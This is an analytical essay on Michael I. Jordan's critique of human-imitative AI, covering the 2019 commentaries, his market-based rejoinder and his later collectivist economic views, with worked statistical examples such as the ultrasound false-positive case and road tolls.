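# Michael I. Jordan's "The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" and the dispute over human-imitative AI

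## What the essay of 2018 and 2019 argued

"Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" is an essay by Michael I. Jordan, a professor of statistics and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Jordan studied psychology, mathematics and cognitive science before becoming a leading figure in machine learning, which designs algorithms to find patterns in data and make predictions or decisions from them. He posted the essay on Medium in April 2018. A month later, Wright (2018) recommended it to computing researchers in *Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the Computing Community Consortium's blog. The Harvard Data Science Review published the essay with eleven commentaries in its first issue in July 2019.

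Jordan argues that public discussion of AI focuses on one aim, building a machine that thinks and reasons like a human, which he calls human-imitative AI. He describes two other aims. Intelligence augmentation (IA) uses computation and data to extend what people can know, create or decide, as a search engine extends memory. Intelligent infrastructure (II) is a web of computation, data and physical things that supports many people at once, such as a medical or transport system. Jordan thinks II in particular needs a new branch of engineering, and that the excitement over human-like machines draws attention away from building it.

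Others in the dispute use different terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in most of them. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Human-imitative AI overlaps heavily with AGI, but Jordan's phrase stresses likeness to a human mind, which AGI does not require. Jordan mentions fears of superhuman machines only in passing.

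### The ultrasound case

The essay opens with a story from about 2004, when Jordan's wife was pregnant. At an ultrasound, a geneticist pointed to white spots around the heart of the fetus. She told the couple that the spots were markers for Down syndrome and that their risk had gone up to 1 in 20. Amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from the womb with a needle, would show whether the fetus had the syndrome, but the procedure had a roughly 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

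Jordan looked for the source of the 1 in 20 figure and found a British study from about ten years earlier that had established the spots as a predictor. He noticed that the clinic's scanner had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the machine in that study, and he concluded that the spots on the scan were probably noise. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why Down syndrome diagnoses had risen a few years before, when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the amniocentesis and had a healthy daughter.

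Bayes' rule shows where the error lies. Write D for "the fetus has Down syndrome" and S for "the scan shows a spot". Then:

P(D | S) = P(S | D) × P(D) / [P(S | D) × P(D) + P(S | not D) × P(not D)]

The calculation needs the risk before the scan, the rate of spots in affected fetuses and the rate in unaffected ones. Jordan gives none of these, so the numbers that follow are illustrative. Take a prior risk of 1 in 200, with spots in 25% of affected and 2.4% of unaffected fetuses. The risk after a spot is 0.00125 / (0.00125 + 0.02388), or about 1 in 20, which is the geneticist's figure. Now suppose that a sharper scanner adds noise spots to a random 10% of all scans. Some of that noise lands on scans that already had a spot, so the two rates rise to 32.5% and 12.16%. In a population of 200,000 pregnancies the results look like this:

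| Illustrative figures | Older scanner | Sharper scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Affected fetuses with a spot | 250 of 1,000 | 325 of 1,000 |
| Unaffected fetuses with a spot | 4,776 of 199,000 | 24,198 of 199,000 |
| Risk of Down syndrome after a spot | about 1 in 20 | about 1 in 75 |

A clinic that still quotes 1 in 20 overstates the risk almost fourfold, although all the original study's numbers were right for the machine it used. A spot still indicates a higher risk, since 1 in 75 is well above 1 in 200. But if every woman with a spot chose amniocentesis, the procedure would end about 82 pregnancies with the sharper scanner, compared with about 17 with the older one. A rough calculation, which Jordan does not show, convinced him that many thousands of people worldwide had received the same diagnosis on the same day and that some babies had died needlessly.

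Later data suggest that he was right to distrust the figure. Wrede, Knippel and colleagues (2020), in *Isolated Echogenic Cardiac Focus*, examined records of 104,001 pregnancies from a German prenatal centre with high-resolution machines. A spot with no other abnormality appeared in 11.49% of fetuses with Down syndrome and in 4.29% of those with normal chromosomes. The first rate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, 2.68, the factor by which a spot multiplies the odds of Down syndrome. It raises a prior risk of 1 in 200 to about 1 in 75, the same as the illustrative result for the sharper scanner. To reach 1 in 20, the risk before the scan would have to be about 1 in 52. The mother's age or an earlier test might have put it that high, but Jordan does not say, so the geneticist may have had better grounds for the number than the story shows.

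His explanation of the spots has weaker support. *Echogenic intracardiac focus* (2003), a study of 200 routine scans in San Francisco, found true spots in 5.5% of them and false ones in 17%. The false spots came from ordinary heart structures that reflected the sound beam strongly. This confirms that false positives were common around the time of Jordan's scan, but it suggests that echoes and the examiner's judgement were to blame more than pixel noise. That judgement varies a good deal. *Echogenic intracardiac foci detection and location in the second-trimester ultrasound* (Jones, Battaglia and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a Welsh study in which a quality panel confirmed only 615 of 858 reported spots.

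Jordan saw the case as more than one clinic's mistake, because a medical system had measured something in one place, drawn a conclusion, and applied it years later somewhere else without checking that the conditions still held. He borrows the term "provenance" from database research for what was missing, which is a record of where data came from, what people inferred from it, and whether that inference fits the present case. The population can change as well as the machine's resolution. Oyelese, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing reporting and communication of isolated echogenic intracardiac foci*, put the rate of spots at 4% to 7% of fetuses with normal chromosomes in general, but as high as 25% to 30% in fetuses of Asian descent. A false-positive rate from one population can therefore mislead badly in another, even on the same machine.

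Later developments fit Jordan's diagnosis rather well. Screening of fetal DNA in the mother's blood, introduced in 2011, detects over 99% of Down syndrome cases, and a reassuring result leaves a risk below 1 in 10,000. Tripling a risk that small still leaves it negligible, so Oyelese and colleagues regard an isolated spot as a normal variant if the DNA result is reassuring and the detailed scan is otherwise normal. They also find that reporting habits have changed little, and clinics still tell patients about the spot even though a better test has made the old inference obsolete.

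Jordan could trace one figure back to its source because he is a trained statistician. He wants a medical system that does this for everyone, without such detailed human attention to each case. Wright took a different lesson from the essay, that people cannot skip the detailed oversight of AI. Both worry about unnoticed errors, but Jordan's remedy is better design, because there will never be enough statisticians to check every case.

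Jordan compares the present state of such systems to construction before civil engineering, when people built bridges without a theory of structures and some fell. He thinks the ingredients of the new discipline already exist (information, algorithms, data, uncertainty, computing, inference and optimization), but the principles for combining them safely do not. Because the systems run on data from and about people, he also wants the social sciences and humanities involved.

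### Three aims under one name

Jordan says most of what the public calls AI is machine learning under a new name. Companies such as Amazon were already using it by about 2000 to detect fraud, predict supply and recommend products. Hardly any of this was an attempt to reproduce human thought. Calling all of it AI suggests that a better fraud detector is a step towards an artificial mind, and that anyone who wants such tools should fund the pursuit of such a mind.

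His examples of IA include search engines, machine translation, and programs that generate sounds and images for artists. In 2018 he thought these services did no high-level reasoning and mostly matched strings and did calculations in ways that people found useful. For II he returns to medicine and imagines a system that connects doctors, devices, blood tests, genetic data and the research literature, and that tracks the reliability of each item much as banks track payments. Such a system would go further than the "internet of things", the project of connecting everyday objects to the network. He said in Synced's *Michael I. Jordan Interview* later in 2018 that this project mostly aimed to give each object an address, and that the next problem is to let the objects share data and draw coherent inferences from it.

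Jordan uses history to support the split. John McCarthy, then at Dartmouth College, coined "artificial intelligence", apparently to set his programme apart from that of Norbert Wiener at MIT. Wiener had named his field cybernetics and tied it to statistics, information theory and control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. McCarthy drew on logic instead. Jordan argues that Wiener's agenda prevailed under McCarthy's label. His main example is backpropagation, which trains neural networks by working backwards from an error to find how much each adjustable number in the network contributed to it. Control theorists developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and engineers used it to plan the thrusts of the Apollo spacecraft. David Rumelhart rediscovered it in the early 1980s.

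McCarthy's own recollection bears out the rivalry. In *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, McCarthy (1988) wrote that he invented the term partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its focus on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener "as a guru" nor to argue with him. Jordan dates the term to the late 1950s, which is slightly too late. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), a typescript dated 31 August 1955, already used it.

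The label "human-imitative" fits the founders less well. McCarthy insisted that the Dartmouth group had considered human behaviour only as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks, and that only Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were interested in it for its own sake. The group did propose that machines solve problems "now reserved for humans", so human ability was the standard. But a machine can meet that standard by methods unlike a human's, and much of the later dispute concerns such machines.

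The mathematics of backpropagation came from control theory, as Jordan says, but he leaves out that the people who revived it were trying to understand minds. The group around Rumelhart, Jordan's doctoral adviser, built neural networks as models of human cognition, and Jordan belonged to it. This weakens his suggestion that progress since the 1960s owes little to the human-imitative aim. Even if the methods had come purely from engineering, that would not show where they lead.

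### The argument against waiting for human-like machines

Jordan then asks whether work on human-imitative AI is the best or only way to make progress on IA and II. In 2018 the most celebrated results in machine learning were in computer vision, speech recognition, game-playing and robotics, all areas close to human skills. He gives three reasons against simply waiting for more results like these.

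Jordan first argued that human-imitative AI had achieved limited success and was still very far from its goal, despite what newspapers suggested.

Jordan also argues that success in those areas would not be sufficient. A self-driving car that sees and steers as well as a person replaces one driver, but a transport system has to manage all the vehicles together. Jordan expects the finished system to look more like air-traffic control than like today's roads full of loosely coordinated, inattentive drivers, and to use far more data than air-traffic control does. In the Synced interview, he gave the example of travel to an airport, where the scarce resource is the capacity of each road. A navigation service that sends everyone down the best road creates a jam there, which better vision in each car would not prevent.

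Jordan also argues that success in human-imitative AI is not necessary for solving IA and II problems. Some people hold that human-imitative AI includes these two aims, because a machine with human-level intelligence would be our best chance of achieving them. Jordan answers with the history of engineering. Civil engineering did not develop through plans for an artificial bricklayer, and people who wanted chemical factories worked out principles for the factory itself rather than first creating an artificial chemist and asking it how to build one.

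The claim that success in human-imitative AI would be insufficient is hard to dispute if success means human-level vision, speech or driving. It is much less obvious if success means a machine that can do everything a human engineer can do, because such a machine could also work on the design of the transport system. The chemist analogy shows that people can build factories without an artificial chemist, but the view Jordan is attacking holds only that developing one would be the best bet. No chemical engineer ever had the option of waiting a few years for a machine chemist, so the precedent doesn't show whether waiting would have been foolish.

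Jordan comes close to this difficulty when he considers a related argument, that human intelligence is the only kind we know and so the natural thing to copy first. He replies that humans reason badly in some respects and did not evolve to make decisions on the scale of a modern II system, or to cope with the uncertainty that comes with it. A defender could answer that an AI system would correct the flaws of human intelligence as well as imitate it, and would scale to problems of any size. Jordan calls this science fiction and says that such speculation is entertaining but should not be the main strategy when IA and II problems are already pressing.

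Jordan's reply is persuasive if machines of this kind are very far away, but much less so if they are near. He does not claim that they are impossible, and he gives no separate reason to think they would fail. So the third step, which reads like a logical point about what is necessary, depends on the forecast in the first.

Jordan was less strict in conversation. When Synced asked whether II requires human-imitative AI, he said that participants in simple markets need little intelligence. A passenger using the Chinese ride-hailing service DiDi, for example, only has to state a destination. But he said that markets work better when participants know more and act more reliably, and that human-imitative systems would become better participants in some markets, bringing the two lines of work together. He also said that he had never meant the three categories as the only way to think.

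### What Jordan thought remained to be done

Jordan argues that II faces several difficulties that are not central to research on human-like machines. Knowledge is spread across many places, changes quickly, and is likely to be inconsistent when combined, as when two hospitals' records of the same marker disagree. Some decisions must be made on a local device to be timely, while the heavy computing takes place in distant data centres. Data are plentiful on some individuals and thin on most, so an average that suits the typical patient can serve an unusual one badly. Organisations that would all gain from pooled data may be competitors or answer to different authorities. The people in the system also have their own aims, so Jordan wants II to include market mechanisms, such as prices or auctions, to coordinate people who each hold private information and preferences. He developed this idea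 much further in his reply to the commentaries.

He also thinks that the excitement has been bad for human-imitative AI itself. Researchers were collecting data, training large neural networks and demonstrating narrow human skills, with few explanatory principles to show for it. Meanwhile he counted four classical problems as unsolved:

- bringing meaning and reasoning into systems that process language
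- inferring and representing cause and effect
- representing uncertainty in a form that computers can handle efficiently
- building systems that form and pursue long-term goals

Jordan explained the problem of uncertainty to Synced with a medical example. Anyone choosing a treatment has to allow for many unmeasured processes in the patient's body, which more data of the same kind will not reveal. Statisticians can estimate how unsure they should be with methods such as the bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on many random resamples of the data to see how much the answer varies. These methods take a lot of computing, and he thought machine-learning researchers had given them too little attention.

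### Which claims depend on which

Jordan mixes four kinds of claim, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. His claim about terminology is the most secure. "AI" did refer to several different aims in 2018, and the confusion would have been just as real if a human-level machine had already existed. One can accept this and still doubt that "human-imitative" is the right name for what McCarthy and his colleagues were trying to do.

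Part of Jordan's claim about engineering doesn't depend on a forecast. Systems that apply conclusions from one setting to another were already doing harm, and the ultrasound case is a reason to improve them whether or not machines come to think. Jordan goes further when he says that human-imitative AI should not be the principal strategy for IA and II. This claim compares two uses of effort, so it depends on how soon human-imitative AI might deliver results and how much it could do.

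His argument therefore depends on his forecasts more than the space he gives them suggests. He says that human-imitative AI is very far off and that computers will not, for the foreseeable future, match people at reasoning abstractly about real situations. He attaches no dates or probabilities and names no test that would show him wrong. His evidence is the four unsolved problems, which are good evidence of the state of the field in 2018 but much weaker evidence of how fast it was moving. Developments since then have counted against this part of the essay.

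The claim about distraction also depends on the forecasts, because thinking about human-level machines wastes time only if they are remote or unimportant, and people who fear them deny both. It also assumes that attention to one aim takes attention away from the others, and Jordan offers no measurements of funding or research effort to support this. He told Synced that small companies wrongly hoped to solve big problems by proposing an intelligent device, and that hardware makers had a financial interest in keeping the enthusiasm going. But other remarks of his count against the claim. He said that AI had brought many more students into the field, that a good number of them would move on to broader problems, and that this was "only good".

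## The eleven commentaries of 2019 and Jordan's reply

The eleven commentaries in the Harvard Data Science Review came from thirteen authors, most of them statisticians or computer scientists. Jordan answered them in a rejoinder titled "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics". He found that many of them strongly agreed with his distinction between human-imitative AI and other aims. He thought two did not, and he was grateful to them for a reason to say where he thought effort should go instead.

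### The two who rejected the framing

Brendan McCord, a technology executive, asked what should guide AI researchers if the brain did not, and found it "exceedingly difficult to imagine what other intelligence there could be." Jordan quotes only a few sentences from McCord and from the other dissenter, the MIT financial economist Andrew Lo, so their full arguments may have been stronger than these excerpts suggest.

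Jordan replied to McCord that a second kind of intelligence is easy to find, and gave markets as his example. He said human-imitative AI was as "grand and worthy" as brain science, because the two might one day explain in mathematical terms what thought is. He objected only to making human-imitative AI the main goal of information technology, which he called unrealistic because we are very far from understanding thought.

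This reply assumes that engineers must understand thought before they can build a machine that does what thought does. Jordan's own essay gives a reason to doubt that, because in it he complained that researchers were getting results from large neural networks with few principles to explain them. If engineers can build systems that work before they understand why, the fact that a theory of the mind is far off doesn't mean that a capable machine is too.

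McCord also thought Jordan had contradicted himself by denying the revolution while describing revolutionary changes. Jordan answered that cheap data collection, computing as a utility and effective data analysis are revolutionary forces. But he said these forces had created new problems, and he would speak of a revolution only once people had solved those problems.

Lo wanted researchers to model human beings computationally, including their frailties and lapses, and to design interfaces and algorithms that improve people's decisions. Jordan called this reasonable but said it amounted to intelligence augmentation, and suggested calling it "stupidity mitigation". He agreed with Lo that people cope badly with modern data, seeing patterns in noise and mistaking correlation for causation, but he did not think modelling these weaknesses was the best way to avoid them.

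Whether he is right depends on who makes the final decision. A program that decides by itself can use sound statistics and ignore the mistakes people make. In the ultrasound case, however, a couple had to decide whether to risk amniocentesis. A clinic that wants its patients to choose well needs to know how they react to a figure such as 1 in 20. Lo's proposal is therefore most useful when a person makes the decision, as in the systems Jordan prefers.

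They also disagreed about the history of AI. Lo described it as a once-unified field that was breaking apart because of its success. Jordan repeated that AI was a new name for machine learning, and guessed that the public relations department of some Californian company had chosen it because it sounded better.

### What Grosz and Welling added

In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"*, the Harvard computer scientist Barbara Grosz (2019) agreed with much of the essay and praised Jordan for showing that many people had failed to separate basic understanding from engineering. But she wrote that he had left out a historical lesson and a crucial dimension of the engineering challenge, and that both should inform the discipline he wanted to create.

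The lesson appears to come from old disputes between AI and human–computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design for users. Jordan says Grosz's commentary revisits these disputes, and his reply is mostly about which side he belongs to. He says neither field took much interest in statistics, optimization or numerical methods, which laid the ground for most of the recent progress. If he had to choose, he would accept the label HCI in a broad sense, because he would rather link computation to the outside world than use it to explore an inner one. He does not say how the old disputes should shape the new discipline, which is what Grosz wanted to use them for.

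Jordan then joked about false positives. He proposed that West Coast researchers share his views and East Coast researchers do not, since this fitted every commentator he had discussed so far. An AI system that tests millions of hypotheses without proper error estimates could easily "discover" such a rule. If eleven commentators each agreed or disagreed with him, and a program checked a million irrelevant yes-or-no facts about them, with each answer as random as a coin toss, each fact would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the pattern of agreement perfectly, either directly or in reverse. The program would find about 977 facts that matched perfectly but were worthless as predictors.

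Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, wrote about industry. Jordan agreed with him that companies' involvement was an essential and even revolutionary part of the field. But Jordan accused companies of repeatedly promising that AI would solve problems it was "not remotely prepared to solve". He saw the promise as a way to avoid rethinking a business model that depends on an easy but unhealthy use of the internet. He said he had a particular company in mind but did not name it.

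### Recycled intelligence and inherited limits

Jordan found the commentary by the Stanford statistician David Donoho particularly helpful. In *Comments on Michael Jordan's Essay "The AI Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"*, Donoho (2019) used the phrase "recycled intelligence" for a now common method, in which people record their own decisions on a task and a program reuses them in new cases. Recycled decisions can be as good as or better than human ones, because a program does not tire or act on impulse. But Donoho denied that this augments human intelligence, since it adds nothing to the range of things humans can do, and he warned that it "may give systematically wrong answers". His example was the spell-checker, which is as likely to create a memorable error in the text of an excellent and careful speller as to improve it. Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which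 Needs Economics to Help It Along?*, a blog post of July 2019, quotes the central passage of Donoho's commentary.

Jordan thought the phrase described supervised learning very well. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples labeled with the right answer, often by people. The Welsh ultrasound study shows how this can go wrong, because a program that learned from its original reports would treat as genuine the 243 spots that the quality panel did not confirm. Plenty of data might average out some of the examiners' errors if they were random, but if the examiners tended to mistake the same kinds of echo for a spot, the program would learn to make the same mistake.

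Jordan counts machine translation as intelligence augmentation, but by Donoho's standard translation programs only recycle human work, because they learn largely from texts that people have already translated. Whether they augment intelligence depends largely on whose abilities one considers. A translation program may do nothing beyond human ability, but it lets someone who knows no Portuguese read a Portuguese newspaper. Similarly, a spell-checker helps a poor speller much more than a good one.

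Jordan's one qualification was that supervised learning is not the whole of modern AI. In reinforcement learning, a program tries vast numbers of actions, often in a simulator, and keeps those that succeed. His example was AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind that beat leading players of the board game Go. This exception is important because such a program can surpass what people have done wherever a simulator can measure success. The two methods also combine well. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on records of human games and then let it improve by playing against itself. Donoho's warning therefore applies only to systems that learn solely by copying.

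Jordan wrote that Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT, discussed what both methods still lacked. Jordan and Brooks were puzzled that many people who sold AI technology thought McCarthy and Turing's goal was within reach.

According to Jordan, three of Donoho's Stanford colleagues noted in *Comments on Michael Jordan’s Essay “The AI Revolution Hasn’t Happened Yet”* (Candès, Duchi and Sabatti, 2019) that a machine that imitates humans inherits their limits. Jordan added that technology had been useful precisely where it exceeded those limits, for instance by detecting light that the eye cannot see.

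He also praised their treatment of fairness, which they based on equality of opportunity rather than outcome. Suppose, for example, that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay it. A lender who wants equal outcomes might give 45 loans to each group. Even with perfect foresight, this lender would refuse 15 people in the first group who would repay and lend to 15 in the second who would default. In one common formal version of equal opportunity, every applicant who would repay has the same chance of a loan, regardless of group, so a lender with perfect foresight could make 60 loans to the first group and 30 to the second. Jordan wanted to add economics to this, so that a system would also consider how much each person values each result, which neither lending rule does.

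The other four commentators mostly extended his argument, and he quotes them with approval:

- Gregory Crane, a classicist at Tufts University, wrote that intelligence augmentation must "now and forever" be the goal of the humanities, and that machine learning matters only if it deepens human understanding.
- Maja Mataric, who builds robots that help people through social contact, reminded designers that health depends on physical activity, social connection and a sense of purpose.
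- Rebecca Willett of the University of Chicago defined engineering as the integration of sciences into useful technology "for human benefit".
- Maria Fasli of the University of Essex pointed out that humans, for all their flaws, decide well under uncertainty and can apply what they learn in one problem to a completely different one.

Jordan quoted Fasli partly to keep readers from taking his essay as an argument against research on human-imitative AI. Her remark also counts against the emphasis he and Lo put on how badly humans reason. Humans can apply a lesson from one domain in a new one, and that ability is a good reason to want a machine that can do the same.

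In his rejoinder, Jordan does not attribute any argument about the dangers of advanced AI to the eleven commentaries, nor does he answer one. Grosz's abstract mentions "potential threats" to society's wellbeing, but only to say that Jordan had brought insight to discussions of them. The harms he discusses in the rejoinder, such as bias, congestion and unhealthy business models, come from systems already in use. A commentator may have raised superhuman machines in passing, but Jordan would probably have answered if one had made them a main objection. The 2019 exchange therefore did little to test his argument against the views of people who think human-level machines may be both near and dangerous.

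### Markets as a second kind of intelligence

To answer McCord, Jordan imagines Martian computer scientists who look down at Earth for something intelligent to copy. They notice human brains but find them daunting, because a brain has around a hundred billion neurons, each a very complicated cell, and the intelligence arises from the network as a whole. Then they notice that nearly every restaurant in a city has the ingredients for every dish on its menu, day after day. This result also comes from small units that make local decisions, each with a small part of the total information, but the Martians may find the system's rules less mysterious than the brain's.

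Jordan says the food system is intelligent "by any reasonable definition" because it adapts to changing conditions, works at small and large scale, and has run for thousands of years. He adds that observers with no attachment to humans might treat it as a single entity, as they would a collection of neurons.

The argument depends heavily on the definition of intelligence. In the same passage, Jordan describes human intelligence as the ability to form abstractions, interpret what one perceives, and reason. A food market does these things only through the people in it, so the Martians' second kind of intelligence would include human brains. Jordan answers that many market decisions demand little of the human, and that researchers could imitate those simple decisions while concentrating on the system as a whole. That is plausible for reordering flour but much less so for inventing a dish or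 deciding to open a restaurant. Jordan does show that researchers can learn from something other than the brain, which McCord doubted, but not that it could do the work for which people want a thinking machine.

Jordan wants microeconomics, the study of how individuals and firms make choices and trade, to become an equal partner in the mixture of computer science and statistics now called AI, not a replacement for computer science. He starts with recommendation systems. If two customers of an online shop have bought many of the same books, the shop can suggest to each what the other has bought. This works for books because a shop can usually get more copies, but a restaurant has a limited number of tables. A system that recommends the same restaurant to thousands of people will fill it and annoy most of them.

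For such cases Jordan proposes a two-way market, in which each side sees the other through a recommendation system. The system would use a diner's tastes, budget and location to pick out a few suitable restaurants from tens of thousands, and would show restaurants their likely diners in the same way. A restaurant with empty tables could then offer a lower price to someone nearby. Jordan would like similar markets to connect listeners with musicians and readers with writers. He expects them to create jobs and thinks they would be a healthier business than platforms that rely on advertising, but he does not estimate how many people could earn a living this way.

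Jordan compares building large information systems without market mechanisms to doing civil engineering without gravity. Gravity sometimes makes bridges fall, and engineers learn to work with it. Markets likewise need regulation, which takes time and experience to get right. The comparison works well for incentives, which affect a system whether or not its designers think about them. It works less well for markets, because people choose a market's rules, unlike the law of gravity.

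The Conversable Economist post quoted most of this argument. It mentioned "all sorts of issues and concerns" without listing them, but said the argument had "an interesting force and plausibility". The airport traffic example makes some of those issues easier to see.

### The route to the airport

In the rejoinder, Jordan returns to the navigation app that sends everyone to the airport by the same road. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 drivers can take either of two roads, a set-up close to one that the economist Arthur Pigou discussed in 1920. Road A takes 10 + 0.5n minutes when n drivers use it, and road B always takes 40 minutes.

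Road A takes 10 minutes when empty, so a naive app sends everyone there and each trip takes 60 minutes. If drivers can see the traffic and choose for themselves, they switch to B until the two roads take equally long. That happens when 60 drivers are on A (10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40), and every trip then takes 40 minutes. The drivers now get no benefit from having road A, since all of them could have made the trip in 40 minutes on B.

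The total time for all drivers is n(10 + 0.5n) + 40(100 − n), or 4,000 − 30n + 0.5n², which is lowest at n = 30. Drivers don't reach this number on their own because each extra car on A delays every other car there by half a minute, and the driver who causes the delay does not bear it. With 30 cars on the road, the delay to others is about 15 minutes. A toll that drivers consider as bad as 15 extra minutes makes them take that delay into account. Road A then takes 25 minutes plus the toll, which feels the same as 40 minutes on B.

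| | Drivers on A | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app sends everyone down A | 100 | 60 | – | 60 |
| Drivers choose the quicker road | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drivers choose, with a toll on A | 30 | 25 | 40 | 35.5 |

An app that takes account of traffic produces the largest gain, cutting the average journey from 60 minutes to 40, without any market. The toll cuts the average by another 4.5 minutes, but the drivers are no better off, because those on B still take 40 minutes and those on A pay a toll worth as much as the time they save. The whole benefit goes to whoever collects the toll, so the drivers gain from it only if the collector returns the money or spends it on something they want.

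Jordan's main point was that the case for a market becomes stronger when some drivers are in more of a hurry than others. Suppose 30 of the drivers would pay $1 to save a minute and the other 70 would pay only 20 cents. Taking A instead of B saves 15 minutes, which is worth $15 to a hurried driver and $3 to a relaxed one. With a $6 toll on A, the 30 hurried drivers would take A and the other 70 would take B. Each hurried driver would gain $9 after paying the toll, and the others' trip would still take 40 minutes, as it did before. The time saved would be worth $450. An app that picked 30 drivers at random to take A would produce the same average journey of 35.5 minutes, but on average only 9 of the 30 would be in a hurry, and the time saved would be worth $198.

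Jordan thinks technology companies go wrong here because they assume their computers should work out what each user wants. How much of a hurry someone is in depends on the day and the moment, and he says companies could never collect enough data to know it. People wouldn't want them to either, since it would mean prying into private thoughts. A price lets drivers act on what they know about themselves without telling anyone.

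But willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as urgency. A nurse who is late for a shift may be unable to afford a $6 toll that a rich driver with an hour to spare can easily pay. The fast road would then go to the driver who needs it less, and this would count as a success in the calculation above, which values time by what people will pay for it. Jordan does not discuss this problem, though he leaves room for a solution when he says that drivers would pay "in some currency". A city could give every driver the same number of credits each month, which they could save for urgent days.

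The example also assumes that someone knows how quickly road A fills up and sets the right toll. In Jordan's more ambitious version, street segments bid on drivers. Such a market would have to find the right prices as traffic changed, and an operator who kept the revenue might prefer to overcharge. Jordan wants the new engineering discipline to study questions like these.

### Retiring the Turing test

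Jordan ended the rejoinder by asking his colleagues to retire the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He wanted to forestall a publicity spectacle that he suspected the public would "soon" witness. After collecting more data and running more trial-and-error searches, some of the people who sold AI would trumpet that they had solved the test. Jordan wrote that the test had been useful to philosophy and to the history of the field, but that it "incentivizes fakery" and is a poor way to measure progress in real-world engineering.

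The complaint about the test is reasonable. A program can pass by copying human typing errors or dodging hard questions, and neither would help a hospital or a transport system. The prediction is harder to assess because it is about what companies would announce, and Jordan does not say whether a machine would actually pass. He expected the announcement to come from more data and more search, which he and Brooks doubted would reach Turing's goal. A machine that did pass would therefore not have changed his mind about how far away that goal was, and he proposed no other test.

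## Jordan's later work and the fate of the essay's forecasts, 2020 to 2026

### The exchange with Stephen Hanson

Stephen José Hanson, a psychologist and brain-imaging researcher at Rutgers University, had known Jordan since graduate school. He answered the 2018 essay with an article whose title began "AI: Nope, the revolution is here", and in June 2021 the two argued about it on video. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) gives the transcript.

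Hanson thought that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, already worked, although nobody could say why. At a conference in about 2017, he had seen Google researchers present excellent machine translation results. When he asked how they dealt with syntax, they said they didn't know much about it and weren't really working with a linguist. Hanson found this both impressive and frightening. Jordan doubted that such work would be very successful in the real world, and Hanson replied that people were already using it. Hanson was right, and engineers went on to build much more capable language systems without a theory of grammar.

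They also disagreed about what counts as AI. Jordan called DeepMind's game-playing programs a "parlour trick" with beautiful mathematics underneath. He praised the company's work on predicting the shapes of proteins as a real contribution to knowledge, but he said it was optimization combined with biological knowledge, not AI. It didn't imitate human thought, since nobody can work out a protein's shape by looking at its formula. In the same conversation, Jordan had ridiculed DeepMind's plan to pursue general intelligence, which he considered a distraction, but that pursuit hadn't kept the company from building something he admired. His way of classifying successes also makes his forecasts hard to test, because if every result is called "optimization" once it works, none can show that human-imitative AI is advancing.

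Neither Jordan nor Hanson expected larger networks to become intelligent by size alone. Hanson said that the search for a network with 70 trillion adjustable numbers that suddenly becomes intelligent would "slide off the cliff at some point". His disagreement with Jordan was more about attitude. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), he told Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that Jordan's belittling remarks risked bringing on an "AI winter", a collapse of interest in the field. Hinton expected no such winter because the networks now did useful work.

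### An economic programme

Jordan spent the following years developing his alternative to human-imitative AI. *How AI Fails Us* (2021), which he co-wrote with Siddarth, Acemoglu and others, argues that the pursuit of autonomous machines fails to recognize intelligence as a social achievement and tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite. Jordan gave the fullest statement of his own view in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025).

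He begins with large language models, networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. He thinks comparing such a model to a culture is as good as the usual comparison to a person, because the model draws on the opinions, phrases and creative work of a great many people. This fairly describes where a model's knowledge comes from, but it doesn't limit what the model can do with that knowledge, just as learning from textbooks doesn't limit the theorems a mathematician can prove.

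Search engines used writers' pages without paying, but they sent readers to those pages in return. A language model answers a reader's question itself, so the writer loses those visits. In Machine Learning Street Talk's May 2026 interview, *Intelligence is collective, not artificial*, Jordan accused developers of taking data without returning any value to the people it came from. He was glad that the AI company Anthropic had started paying people and said this had "got to be the future".

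He does not specify a price, and setting one is hard. One person's writing adds almost nothing to a model trained on billions of other pages, so a price based on its contribution alone would be close to zero. Because the model could not exist without all those pages together, writers would probably have to bargain as a group to be paid much.

Jordan wants engineers to combine computational, inferential and economic thinking. A bank that calculates the average balance of its clients needs only computational thinking. A hospital that wants to know whether a new patient will respond to a treatment needs inferential thinking, because it has to draw conclusions about someone who is not in its database. Economic thinking is needed when the people who supply the data have reasons to mislead. Existing disciplines usually combine two of these styles, and he thinks systems that join people, machines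 and data need all three.

Drug approval, an example he uses in the interview, shows what economics can add to statistics. Suppose that a trial costs a company $10 million, that a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and that approval is worth $1 billion. Testing a useless drug then brings in $50 million on average, five times the cost of the trial, so companies have good reason to submit such drugs. If they submit 900 useless drugs and 100 good ones, and 80% of the good ones pass, the regulator will approve 80 good drugs and 45 useless ones. More than a third of the approved drugs will not work, even though each useless drug had only a 5% chance of passing.

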